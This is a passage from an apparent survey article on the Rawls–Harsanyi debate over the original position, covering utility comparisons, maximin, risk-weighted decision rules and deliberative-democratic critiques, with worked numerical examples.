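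In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi accused Sen of an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", because Sen would have us maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities while refusing to admit that we are utilitarians. Greaves thinks that Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's objection, but was right not to. She compares well-being with the size of a cube. Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. Until someone specifies which, there is no answer to whether one cube is twice as big as another. She suggests that "well-being" was just as indefinite when the early utilitarians used it. On her account, Harsanyi gave the word a precise meaning and did not depart from an earlier one, because it had none.

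This reply depends on there being no other clear way to measure differences in well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, most of which rely on controversial assumptions. For instance, we could measure a state of health by how many years in it are as good as one year in good health, but then we assume that an extra year is worth as much to someone who has already lived long as to anyone else. In their most general method, we rank exchanges directly. Ana might judge that moving from the nightclub flat to the station flat would improve her life more than moving from the top floor to the garden. If she can make enough judgements like this without thinking about gambles, she has the independent measure that Sen wanted, and we can then ask whether it agrees with her utilities.

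Harsanyi's defenders could also try to show that the two must agree because people ought to be neutral about risks to their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. It implies that, for a person with a moderately good life, an even chance of doubling her well-being or losing it all would be just as good as keeping the life she has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead argue indirectly that Harsanyi's premises and the principle of impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality seems the least arbitrary attitude to share. Someone surprised that everyone must have the same attitude to risk might prefer to give up one of the premises.

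Even if Sen is right, the theorems show, surprisingly, that how cautious a person should be when gambling with her own well-being determines how much priority we should give to people who are worse off. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises therefore cannot consistently be a utilitarian about other people and cautious with her own well-being. Sen's objection does not change the observer's calculation, but it means Harsanyi cannot say that the observer chose A because A contains the most welfare.

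### Comparing one person's life with another's

We compare people's utilities all the time. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines that he has a ticket to a Mozart concert he can't attend and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. He has to compare differences in utility, such as how much the evening would add to each friend's life. Neither he nor the observer has to know who is happier overall. If we raise group 1's utilities by 30 under all three sets of institutions, for example, every average rises by 10 and A still comes first.

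Harsanyi thought that such comparisons rest on facts. People with the same resources get different amounts of satisfaction from them because their genes, education and experience differ. If we list all these causes for each person, a single function, which he calls an extended utility function, gives the utility of any position to a person with any psychology. Since this function expresses the laws of psychology, it must be the same for everybody. We know it very imperfectly, and he expects us to make mistakes, especially about people whose culture is far from our own, though a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He admits he might never find out whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or only deceive themselves.

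The impartial observer also has to choose between being one person and being another, and Harsanyi's argument requires all observers to have the same preferences about that. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, offers himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic, even under the conditions academics then had in Britain, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes. He knows that as a financial adviser he wouldn't care much about contributing to knowledge, but he cares about it now, and he has to choose using his present values. He expects that a financial adviser would make the opposite choice.

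Broome then explains why a shared function does not give us shared preferences. Suppose a woman's utility depends on the comfort and excitement in her life, and as she ages she gives more weight to comfort. We might write her utility as

(*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*,

where *t* is her age, *c* her comfort and *e* her excitement. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, this comes to about 3.85 when she is 40 and about 4.01 when she is 80. It would be a mistake to conclude that she would like to be 80. If we multiply the whole formula by 100/*t*, it describes exactly the same tastes at each age, but the figures are now about 9.63 at 40 and 5.02 at 80. Her age explains what she wants, and neither formula contains any information about what age she wants to be.

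In Harsanyi's function, a person's psychology plays the same part as the woman's age. We can learn from the function what academics want and what financial advisers want, but not which of the two anyone would rather be. Mongin reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing predictions from preferences. A banker and a shoemaker may both know exactly how satisfied each is with his life, and the banker may still want to be poor and light-hearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker wants to be rich and worried like the banker.

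Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's first. If I took on all of a financial adviser's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left. Her life would therefore be exactly as good for me as it is for her, and as good for anyone else who took her place. If rational and well-informed people prefer what is better for them, they must all rank these lives the same way.

Broome accepts every step of this argument except the last. He values knowledge and the adviser values an opulent lifestyle, and he doubts that either is irrational, badly informed or objectively wrong. Some lives are certainly better than others, but he doesn't believe there is a scale on which we can always weigh one kind of good against another. The argument would succeed if a good life consisted of a single thing, such as happiness. Harsanyi's admission that we make mistakes doesn't answer this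 objection, because nobody in Broome's example has made one.

Observers who disagree in this way each have their own average. Suppose the people in group 3 are financial advisers. One observer uses the table as it stands and chooses A. Another accepts the advisers' own ranking of their possible lives, including their preferences about risk, but she has an academic's values and thinks the differences between those lives matter half as much. She therefore halves the numbers for group 3, which gives averages of 33.3 for A, 31.7 for B and 34.2 for C, and chooses C. Neither observer has broken any of the four axioms, overruled anyone's preferences about their own life or departed from equal chances.

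Mongin shows that to rule this out, Harsanyi must also assume that all observers have the same preferences about being one person or another. Without that assumption, he can prove only what Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem, in which each observer maximises an average of utilities specific to her.

Harsanyi could drop the appeal to preferences and have the observer ask directly who is better off. Broome is sure that we can make such comparisons, and in *Extended preferences* (1998) he takes the failure to derive them from preferences to refute the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being. Greaves and Lederman, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2018), object less to the idea of preferring to be someone else, but they also conclude that it is not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being. If there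 are facts about who is better off and by how much, direct comparisons would give all observers the same numbers. But Harsanyi would then have little use for the observer. Mongin remarks that people who accept such an objective account would do better to argue for their ethics directly.

### Where the equal chances come from

Harsanyi treats an impartial chooser as ignorant of which position in society they will occupy, and infers that they should assign each position an equal chance. Mongin finds neither step compelling and the second especially easy to criticise. The second step relies on a principle associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, that someone who has no idea which of several possibilities is true should treat them as equally probable. Rawls refused to let the parties in the original position use probabilities of this kind, but one can reject Laplace's principle and still think that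 people should maximise expected utility. Many people who do so hold that rationality requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent.

Such an observer might give herself a 60 per cent chance of being in group 1 and a 20 per cent chance of being in each of the others. Her expected utility is then 34 for A, 36 for B and 37 for C, so she chooses C. Mongin proves a version of the theorem in which observers like her maximise a weighted sum, where each person's weight is the observer's probability of being that person. If she thinks it likely that she will be poor, the interests of the poor count for more. This hardly seems impartial in the ordinary sense, even though she meets Harsanyi's requirement that she not know who she will be.

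We could avoid all this by making the equal chances part of the thought experiment, on the ground that everyone ought to count equally. Most readers probably understand Harsanyi this way, and the stipulation is reasonable. But according to Mongin, the argument then assumes too much of its conclusion, because the equal weights it arrives at were already in its premises. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, also denies that decision theory can settle whether the chooser should have equal probabilities. In his view, Harsanyi grants them to express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls withholds them to express ideals of autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality.

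## Which decision rule the parties should use

A party who doesn't know how likely she is to be any particular person cannot calculate expected utility, so she needs another way to choose. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested maximin, which compares options by how the worst-off group does. In the three sets of institutions that Harsanyi's observer compared, that group gets 10 under A, 30 under B and 25 under C. The observer chose A for its average of 50, but a party who follows maximin chooses B.

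### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls did not recommend maximin for decisions in general. He thought it reasonable only under three conditions:

1. The chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities.
2. She can guarantee herself a result she finds satisfactory, and she cares little about gaining more.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position comes close to meeting all the conditions for using the maximin rule. The veil of ignorance keeps the parties from knowing the probabilities, and the two principles guarantee everyone equal liberties and a decent share of the primary goods. Under the principle of utility, a party might find herself a serf, or persecuted for her religion, if that benefited enough other people.

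Harsanyi and many later critics concentrated on the absence of probabilities, but Rawls wrote in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) that this plays a fairly minor part in his argument, which depends mainly on how good the guaranteed result is and how bad the alternatives could be. This seems right about religious liberty, because someone who might turn out to be devout would hardly accept a risk of persecution just because she learned that it was exactly one in ten.

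The change also brings Rawls closer to Harsanyi. Suppose the figures for A, B and C are incomes instead of utilities, and that an income of 30 buys a decent life. More money than that adds little, while less is a serious hardship:

| Income | 10 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 65 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 60 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 |

The average utility is now about 62.7 for A, 92 for B and 82.7 for C. A utilitarian would therefore choose B too, so choosing B does not require maximin.

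Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, suspects Rawls of running two arguments together. The first is utilitarian in character, though Rawls would dislike the description, and it requires that there be little to gain above the guaranteed level. The second doesn't need that assumption, because it holds that some outcomes are so bad that no gain is worth any risk of them.

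### The flight to Chicago

In 1975, Harsanyi criticized maximin using cases from ordinary life. Suppose you live in New York and have a tedious, badly paid job. Someone offers you a much better one in Chicago, but it starts tomorrow, so you would have to fly and accept a very small chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome if you take the job is death, while the worst outcome if you decline is keeping the tedious job. Under maximin, you should therefore stay in New York, and by the same reasoning you should never cross a road.

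Harsanyi raised two further cases against the difference principle. In the first, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. The patient with cancer is worse off, so the difference principle seems to give him the drug. In the second, a society can spend its spare money either on educating a gifted mathematician or on training someone with a severe mental disability, who would gain very little from it. Harsanyi concluded that Rawls's theory discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone lucky enough to have money, health or talent.

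Rawls replied that the parties choose only once, cannot revoke their choice, and bind their descendants as well as themselves. He also said that he meant his criterion for the main institutions of a society, not for doctors' decisions about how to treat their patients.

The irrevocability of the parties' choice does not explain why they should be more cautious than the traveller, since a fatal plane crash is also irrevocable. The fact that they choose only once does not explain it either, because Harsanyi derives the expected utility rule from axioms that apply to a single choice, not from the claim that gains and losses even out over many gambles.

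Rawls's own conditions for using maximin give him a better answer to the Chicago case. You know that the risk is tiny, your present job is far from satisfactory, and you have a lot to gain, so he would not recommend maximin to you either. Harsanyi pointed out that his examples do not depend on scale, and a health ministry could indeed face the doctor's choice for thousands of patients. But Rawls worked out the difference principle on the assumption that everyone's health falls within a normal range, so the doctor case shows at most that his theory is incomplete.

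### Whether any risk is too small to matter

Daskal traces the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi to continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility. If someone prefers a very good life to a decent one, and a decent life to servitude, continuity implies that she should accept some risk of servitude for a very good life, provided the risk is small enough.

The earlier choice between two societies shows how much this implies. In the society with bonded servants, everyone else had a utility of 10, and in the society without them everyone had 9. Suppose we now set a servant's utility at minus one million. If *p* is the proportion of servants, the expected utility of the first society is

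10(1 − *p*) − 1,000,000*p* = 10 − 1,000,010*p*.

This is still more than 9 as long as fewer than about one person in a million is a servant. A larger negative number would lower the permitted proportion, but no finite number would reduce it to zero. Someone who wants to exclude servitude altogether has to deny continuity. She could say that servitude lies below a threshold, and that a chooser should first maximise her chance of being above the threshold and consider other benefits only to break a tie.

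According to Daskal, this is the most natural way for a Rawlsian to answer Harsanyi, but it fails as a defence of the difference principle. If the figures for A, B and C are again read as utilities, a threshold of 20 eliminates A, because group 1 gets only 10. Everyone is above the threshold under both B and C, so the chooser picks C, which has the higher average. She would pick B only if the threshold were between 25 and 30. The difference principle prefers a higher minimum at every level, so defending it this way would require a new threshold for each comparison.

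Daskal also has doubts about thresholds as such. He discusses the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who thinks they are common and places one between fulfilling a major project, such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player, and avoiding a mild headache. Daskal agrees that he would put up with a headache if the cure posed a real risk to such a project. But he thinks it makes sense to take the cure once the risk is small enough, and he suggests that people who take ibuprofen agree with him or at least act as if they do.

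He allows that a threshold might vindicate part of Rawls's first principle. This is more plausible, because losing the freedom to practise one's religion doesn't seem like just a larger loss of income. Even so, people who value that freedom above any amount of money accept a small risk of being killed when they drive to their place of worship.

### Rawls's separate case for the difference principle

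Rawls came to say that maximin alone does not support the difference principle, and he admitted that he had helped to create the impression that it did. In his 2001 book, he divided the argument into two comparisons. The parties first compare his two principles with unrestricted average utility, and the reasoning behind maximin has some force here because some people might lose their basic liberties under average utility. They then compare the two principles with a mixed view that keeps the same liberties and opportunities, guarantees a social minimum, and otherwise maximises average utility. The mixed view has no intolerable outcomes for the parties to avoid.

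For this comparison, Rawls relied on publicity, stability and reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that reciprocity requires everyone to benefit relative to a suitable starting point, which for Rawls is equal division. Rawls did not want to measure benefits from people's present situations in an unequal society, because luck and past injustice would then affect the terms.

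Suppose an equal division would give everyone 20. Institutions A fail the test because they leave group 1 with 10. Everyone gets more than 20 under both B and C, so comparing them with equal division does not settle which to choose. But Rawls also held that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. If society moves from B to C, group 2 gains 5 and group 3 gains 15, while group 1 loses 5. Reciprocity therefore favours B. This argument uses no rule for choosing under uncertainty, and one could put it to people who know which group they belong to.

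### Giving extra weight to the worse outcomes

Lara Buchak defends a rule that lies between maximin and expected utility in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, introduces it through a less familiar way of calculating expected utility. We begin with the worst outcome, since the chooser is sure to get at least that. We then add each possible improvement, multiplied by her probability of getting at least that much. For institutions A, this gives

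10 + 2/3 × 30 + 1/3 × 60 = 50,

the same average as before. Two thirds is her chance of being in group 2 or group 3, and so of getting at least the 30 units that group 2 has beyond group 1. One third is her chance of also getting the further 60 that group 3 has.

Buchak's chooser replaces each of these probabilities with a number that reflects her attitude to risk. If the outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the value of an option is

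*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂).

The function *r* expresses how much a chance of improvement is worth to her. One of Buchak's examples for a cautious person is *r*(*p*) = *p*², which turns 2/3 into 4/9 and 1/3 into 1/9. The values are then:

- A: 10 + 4/9 × 30 + 1/9 × 60 = 30.0
- B: 30 + 4/9 × 10 + 1/9 × 10 ≈ 35.6
- C: 25 + 4/9 × 20 + 1/9 × 20 ≈ 36.1

The effect is the same as giving the worst-off group a weight of 5/9, the middle group 3/9 and the best-off group 1/9. If *r*(*p*) is simply *p*, we are back to expected utility. If *r* turns every probability below 1 into 0, only the worst outcome counts and the rule becomes maximin. The three rules disagree completely about the table:

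| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 50 | 40 | 45 | A |
| Maximin | 10 | 30 | 25 | B |
| Risk-weighted, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 30.0 | 35.6 | 36.1 | C |

Buchak holds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. The parties would follow this rule rather than their own temperaments, and would choose a principle that gives more weight to the interests of the worse off while still giving some weight to everyone's.

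Weithman objects that the parties cannot have the probabilities this rule needs. Buchak gives each party an equal chance of being each person, so a party's chance of belonging to a class depends on how many people are in it. The sizes of the classes can easily change which option is chosen. If 60 per cent of people belonged to group 3 and 20 per cent to each of the others, the same cautious chooser would value A at 50.8, B at 40 and C at 45, and choose A. Maximin would still select B, because under that rule it doesn't matter how many people are in the worst position as long as someone is.

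Weithman doubts that anybody could know the sizes of the classes in advance. To predict them under average utilitarianism, the parties would have to know what wages would attract people to the necessary jobs. Those wages depend on how each person weighs leisure against money and how much people's satisfaction depends on what their neighbours have. Weithman calls this a conjecture that he cannot prove.

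Buchak imagines that we discover laws of human behaviour from which the parties could work out the sizes of the social classes. She sees no reason to hide this information, since knowing how many people will be rich would not tempt anyone to favour herself. Weithman agrees that it would not make the parties partial, but he thinks the original position has to express more than impartiality. Rawls wanted principles that hold for people simply because they are free and equal moral persons. If the parties chose a principle because of the class sizes in their own society, they could not use it to criticise whatever produced those sizes, which might include an unjust labour market. And if different principles suited different societies, we would want to know what deeper principle explained the differences.

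He accepts that Buchak's approach may be right for questions such as how to distribute scarce medical resources, where the answer probably has to depend on local facts.

Buchak could reply to the point about local facts that the parties can adopt her principle without knowing the class sizes and leave those to the legislators who apply it. Rawls's parties likewise adopt the difference principle without knowing how much the least advantaged will get. For a party with an equal chance of being anyone, her principle picks out the best distribution in each society, whatever its class sizes. But this only works if the party considers each possible society separately, because on Buchak's rule someone can prefer one option in every situation she might be in and still prefer another before she knows which situation she is in. Either way, the party needs an equal chance of being each person, and Weithman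 rejects that assumption too.

### A case against the difference principle without those chances

Gustafsson (2018) argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the parties would reject the difference principle even granting that they cannot estimate their chances of being anyone in particular. In his view, they may still consider other risks a society could face, as long as the probabilities have some factual basis. In the revised edition of his 1971 book, Rawls says that the veil excludes all knowledge of likelihoods, but Gustafsson takes this to mean likelihoods about the parties' actual society and their place in it. Without any probabilities, the parties could not judge principles for distributing risks.

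Suppose that a society consists of Ana and Ben, who could each stand for half of a larger population. Under one set of institutions, a fair coin toss will give one of them 5 and the other 1. Under another set, both are certain to get 2. If the difference principle applies to outcomes, it selects the second set, because someone is bound to end up with 1 under the first. But the first set gives Ana and Ben each an expectation of 3. A party can therefore see, without knowing how likely she is to be Ana, that a different principle would give her better prospects whoever she is.

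Rawls can avoid this result by applying the difference principle to people's expectations instead, and Gustafsson thinks that is what he intended. The lowest expectation is 3 under the risky institutions and 2 under the others, so the principle now recommends the risk. Gustafsson then describes a case with a later decision:

- The society can adopt safe institutions, which give Ana and Ben 4 each, or risky ones.
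- If it adopts the risky ones, chance favours either Ana or Ben, with equal probability.
- Once everyone knows who is lucky, the society can keep the risky institutions, which give the lucky person 9 and the other 1, or reform them so that both get 3.

At the outset, each person can expect 5 if the society keeps the risky institutions whatever happens. But once someone, such as Ana, has been unlucky, she can expect only 1, and the difference principle requires reform. A society that did not foresee this would end up with 3 for everyone. One that did would choose the safe institutions and get 4. Both are less than the 5 each person could expect under a principle that let the society stick to its plan.

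Gustafsson uses a simpler case to answer the possible objection that a society chooses its basic institutions only once. Chance first favours either Ana or Ben. The society then makes its only choice, either 9 for the favoured person and 1 for the other, or 3 for both. The difference principle selects 3 for both, although before the chance event each person had an expected payoff of 5 from a policy of allowing the inequality.

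We could also fix a time, such as the founding of the society, and measure everyone's expectations from then. Under the principle, the society would then have to stick to its original plan. Gustafsson thinks any such date is arbitrary, since societies rarely have an exact beginning and generations overlap. Fixing a date also conflicts with Rawls's requirement that people reach the same principles whenever they enter the original position.

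In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) reply that Gustafsson's cases beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. They add that the cases ignore the constraints of fairness in the original position, where claims of rationality come second to claims of impartiality. On their view, a correctly modelled original position does lead to the difference principle.

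The charge of begging the question seems unfair to Gustafsson's first case. He compares what each person can expect under each set of institutions, without adding Ana's gains to Ben's. The charge is more convincing when the society decides after the chance event. Ana would then have to live on 1 so that Ben could have 9, on the grounds that she once had the same chance as he did. This is different from a gambler having to live with the result of her own bet.

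A party who must agree in good faith would ask whether she could accept that if she were Ana. Her answer surely depends on what a level of 1 is like. If it means a modest but secure life, she might accept it, and then Gustafsson is right that the difference principle deprives her of something. If it means destitution, she could refuse without being unduly afraid of risk.

### Ignorance about oneself and ignorance about the world

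So far, the parties have been ignorant in two ways, about who they are and about what will happen to their society. In *Original position arguments*, De Coninck and Van De Putte (2024) study what follows from treating these as a single kind of ignorance. They begin with a choice that affects several people in several possible states of the world, where nobody knows the probabilities of the states. They then turn it into a choice for one self-interested person who knows neither the state of the world nor which of the people she will be. The original position supports a rule for society if some rule for individuals always selects the same options in the second choice as the social rule selects in the first. The individual's choice must not depend on what other people get, on how we label the states and options, or on whether we copy every state the same number of times.

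It has been proved that the original position supports a social rule exactly when two kinds of swap leave the rule's verdict unchanged. In the first, people swap what they would get within any one state of the world. In the second, one person swaps what she would get in one state for what she would get in another. Each swap must be the same for every option.

Average expected utility passes, and so does a strict version of the difference principle, where we judge each option by the worst thing that could happen to anyone in any state. Two mixed rules fail. One maximises the expected utility of the person with the worst prospects, and the other maximises the expected level of whoever turns out to be worst off. These correspond to the two versions of the difference principle that Gustafsson tested on Ana and Ben.

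The strict version also has a problem. Gustafsson imagines a choice between two sets of institutions. The first has a 99 per cent probability of giving everyone 101, and otherwise gives everyone 1. The second is certain to give one person 2 and another 3. The strict version selects the second, although the first has no inequality and gives everyone an expectation of 100.

A further example from De Coninck and Van De Putte helps to explain why the mixed rules fail. Here are three policies for Ana and Ben, whose results depend on which of two states is actual:

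| Policy | State 1: Ana, Ben | State 2: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Always favour Ben | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Favour each in one state | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Treat both alike | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A chooser who does not know whether she is Ana or Ben, or which state is actual, faces four possibilities under each policy. She gets 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so she has no reason to prefer any of the policies. Therefore no social rule that the original position supports in this model ranks one policy above another, though most people would object to always favouring Ben, and some would think it best to treat both alike.

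De Coninck and Van De Putte see three defensible responses. The first is to reject the mixed rules, and the second is to conclude that the original position is a poor test of fairness. The third, which they explore further, is to describe the chooser's ignorance in more detail, separating her ignorance of who she is from her ignorance of what the world is like. The original position could then support the mixed rules. Letting her choice depend on the labels of the states would not help, because the original position would then support every social rule.

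If Gustafsson reads Rawls correctly, Rawls's parties may use probabilities about a harvest but not about their own identity. Rawls's view then needs an explanation of why a rational person should treat the two kinds of ignorance differently, because decision theorists who study an ordinary gamble do not ask whether the uncertainty is about the gambler.

### Whether moral ideals determine the rule

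Moehler thinks Rawls and Harsanyi get different results because they set out to model different moral ideals, such as autonomy in Rawls's case. On this view, neither wins the dispute, but we learn from it which ideals, in which formal representation, lead to each conclusion. Many commentators have instead followed Harsanyi in treating the dispute as a question about how to apply decision theory correctly to the original position. Rawls encouraged this by writing that justification is "settled by working out a problem of deliberation".

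The later debate gives this thesis considerable support. Weithman excludes the class sizes for the sake of autonomy, and Motchoulski and Smolenski put impartiality before rationality. If Moehler is right, we have to settle the choice between expected utility and its rivals by moral argument before anyone calculates. Moehler says elsewhere, about his own contract theory, that an attempt to derive moral conclusions from orthodox rational choice theory alone would be open to "many doubts".

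Someone who believes that only one decision rule is rational can accept that moral ideals determine what the parties know and care about, and still deny that those ideals determine what it is rational to do with that knowledge. She can argue that if we also chose the rule to suit our ideals, the parties' choice would add nothing to the case for the principles. She can also point out that Rawls described the parties as rational in the ordinary sense and denied that they had any special attitude to risk.

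She would also say that the parties must use probabilities even if they are given none. A party who follows maximin acts as if she were certain to end up in the worst position, and it is fair to ask why a party should expect that. Finally, people who violate the axioms of expected utility can make a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards, as happened to Ana and Ben under the difference principle. If this is irrational, appealing to a moral ideal does not change that.

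These are serious arguments for expected utility, but they do not establish Harsanyi's conclusion. As we saw, an observer with unequal chances can maximise expected utility and choose C instead of A. The defender's reason for making the chances equal will be moral, so Moehler seems to be right on this point.

His claim that nobody wins is harder to accept when applied to the decision rule itself. If the arguments for the axioms are sound, they count against maximin and Buchak's rule, whatever ideals we hold. Someone who cares about reciprocity could still build it into the conditions of the choice, for instance through the requirement of good faith. Under that requirement, if nobody could willingly live with 10, the parties would drop A before comparing averages. They would then choose C over B because it has the higher expected utility. Buchak's cautious chooser also preferred C.

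## The objection that the parties calculate and do not deliberate

Expected utility, maximin and Buchak's rule select different institutions, but a party who follows any of them is calculating. Deliberative democrats, who hold that public argument among citizens makes laws legitimate, object that nobody should settle principles of justice by calculation. Some complain that the parties arrive with fixed aims, others that a philosopher reasons on everyone else's behalf.

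### Manin on how people form a will

*On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation*, by the French political theorist Bernard Manin, is one of the founding texts of deliberative democracy. It appeared in French in 1985 and in English in 1987. In *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, a review of Manin's collected writings on deliberation, Niesen (2025) presents the essay as a rejection of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of a general will that exists before anyone deliberates. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau even thought this will would emerge more reliably if well-informed citizens did not communicate before they voted.

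Manin turned this around. Pourtois (2013), in *Démocratie délibérative et démocratie électorale*, associates him with the view that what matters is a public deliberation in which every citizen can take part, and not whether decisions conform to a will that citizens already have. As Niesen and Pourtois describe it, the argument has three premises:

1. People do not enter a political debate with a complete and settled will.
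2. They form one by hearing arguments for and against a proposal and weighing them. This is what it means to deliberate.
3. A decision is legitimate because it results from such a process, not because it matches what people wanted beforehand.

Two more premises extend the argument to the original position:

4. A chooser who arrives with a settled criterion and all the information she needs has no will left to form. She only applies the criterion.
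5. The parties are choosers of this kind, because they want primary goods from the start and learn nothing from one another.

If all five are true, the parties do not deliberate, and their choice cannot make anything legitimate. Niesen does not connect the essay with Rawls, but Rawls made the connection easier to draw. Saward (2002), in *Rawls and deliberative democracy*, quotes Rawls as saying that his view of how citizens should vote on fundamental questions is in some ways reminiscent of *The Social Contract*.

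Suppose the landlord lets Ana, Ben and Chloe turn their living room into a fourth bedroom and take in a lodger. If they split the rent of 1,800 euros equally, each share falls from 600 to 450. If Chloe's only aim is to pay as little as possible, she can vote for the lodger without hearing from anybody. But suppose she listens to the other two first. Ana is in favour because she would save 150 euros. Ben says they would have nowhere to eat together, and that if the lodger left, the three of them would owe his share. Afterwards, Chloe realises that she cares more about the shared meals than about the money, and she votes against the lodger. On Manin's view, the vote gets its legitimacy from the fact that she formed her will through the debate, although Ana still disagrees with the result.

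The fourth premise follows from what calculation is. The fifth is open to dispute, since the parties may still have to weigh considerations that no formula ranks for them. The third is about legitimacy, which is different from justice. A parliament can pass an unjust law after a thorough debate, and citizens may have reason to obey it while they campaign against it. Rawls's parties choose standards for judging whether institutions are just, and he never proposed that they replace a parliament. A critic using Manin's argument against Rawls must therefore also claim that principles of justice get their validity from a process of argument.

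### Habermas's complaint about the theorist

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds a view of this kind. According to his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion, knowing what would happen to each person's interests if people generally followed it. The discussion must be open to all of them, give each an equal chance to speak, and be settled only by the better argument. In a 1983 essay, Habermas complained that Rawls presents his principles as an expert's findings rather than as one participant's contribution to a debate about his society's institutions.

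Habermas developed this objection in *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, which the Journal of Philosophy published in 1995 with a reply by Rawls. Immanuel Kant asked each person to consider whether they could will the rule they are acting on as a law for everyone. Habermas thinks this test works only among people who already see the world in much the same way. Otherwise, a person may ask what everyone could want and answer with what they want themselves. Rawls prevents this by removing the information that makes people's answers differ. Habermas would rather add information through real discussion, in which each participant has to understand how a proposal looks to all the others, and they find out together whether they want it as a common rule.

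Habermas also thinks the veil gives Rawls a heavy burden of proof. It must hide everything that could bias the choice without hiding anything that might turn out to matter to justice. A philosopher has to draw this line in advance, and the parties can't correct him, because they don't know what they are missing. The history of the veil gives Habermas some support. When Rawls listed in 1971 what the parties do not know about themselves, he left out their sex. He added it in an article four years later, and Susan Moller Okin, a feminist philosopher, later argued that he still said too little about justice within the family.

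Habermas adds that the citizens of Rawls's well-ordered society inherit the principles chosen in the original position. They can apply these principles and argue about the details, but they cannot reopen the argument over whether the principles are legitimate in their own political life, because that argument has already taken place inside the theory.

*Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998) makes the related objection that Rawls wants principles everyone can accept but takes up the standpoint of one person picked at random instead of inviting anyone to discuss them. The paper calls this approach "monological" and argues that it ignores the different perspectives people legitimately bring to public debate. It recommends an actual dialogue in which participants are willing to change their minds and appeal only to reasons that anyone could accept, whatever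 their class or talents.

The rule about reasons has much the same effect as the veil, and the paper acknowledges the connection. Unlike the veil, however, the rule limits what people may offer as a reason without limiting what they know. A landlord may not argue against rent control on the ground that it would cost him money, but he may still explain what it costs to heat an old building, and tenants who have never owned one could learn from him. Behind the veil, the parties have no knowledge of this kind to share with one another.

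But no actual discussion can include everyone it affects, since some are infants and others are not yet born. Saward favours actual discussion, but he acknowledges that when a real assembly replaces the parties, future generations cannot take part, somebody has to set the agenda, and the members may never agree, so they need a voting rule. He suggests drawing the members at random from the population and relying on campaigners outside the assembly to argue for those who are absent.

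Habermas's principle has the same difficulty. It concerns what everyone affected could accept, and somebody has to judge that before they have all spoken. The contrast between Rawls's one theorist and Habermas's "all affected" is therefore less sharp than it sounds. Habermas's theorist also has to imagine what some people would say, though those who are alive and get a hearing can tell him he is wrong.

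### Benhabib on people without particulars

Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher influenced by Habermas, argued in the 1980s that the parties cannot do what an impartial judge has to do. In *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*, she distinguishes two ways of regarding another person. I can see you as a generalised other, a rational being with the same rights and duties as I have. Or I can see you as a concrete other, with a particular history, character and set of attachments. Her argument against the veil uses this distinction:

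1. To judge a rule impartially, I must be able to look at it from your position as well as mine.
2. For that, I need to know how your position differs from mine.
3. Behind the veil, nobody has any known features that would distinguish one person from another.
4. There is then no other person whose position I could take, only another copy of my own.

Some critics argue that the parties amount to a single chooser, so an agreement among them is redundant. Benhabib's objection is more damaging, because in her view this chooser does not know enough to be impartial.

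In the flat example, a chooser behind a thick veil can consider how a tenant would feel about the worst room, but not how Chloe would feel about it after years of having the worst room in every flat. To tell whether Chloe's indifference is contentment or resignation, the chooser would need to know something about those years, and probably to hear about them from Chloe.

This argument does not strictly apply to Harsanyi's impartial observer, because she knows everyone's tastes and circumstances. But she infers what Chloe wants from the laws of psychology, and Chloe never gets a chance to correct her. Benhabib thinks we learn who other people are largely by letting them tell us, so she would still object if the observer had more information about Chloe.

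A defender of Rawls could answer that the parties choose only the most general principles. In his 1971 book, the veil lifts in stages. People who draw up a constitution know more than the parties, legislators know still more, and judges know the details of the cases before them. Chloe's history can be considered at these later stages. This seems a good answer if the principles are roughly right and the particulars only affect how to apply them. It is weaker if there are injuries that no one would think to protect people against until someone who had suffered them spoke up. Okin's complaint about the family is an example, since many earlier writers on justice had taken the family for granted.

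### Rawls's reply to Habermas

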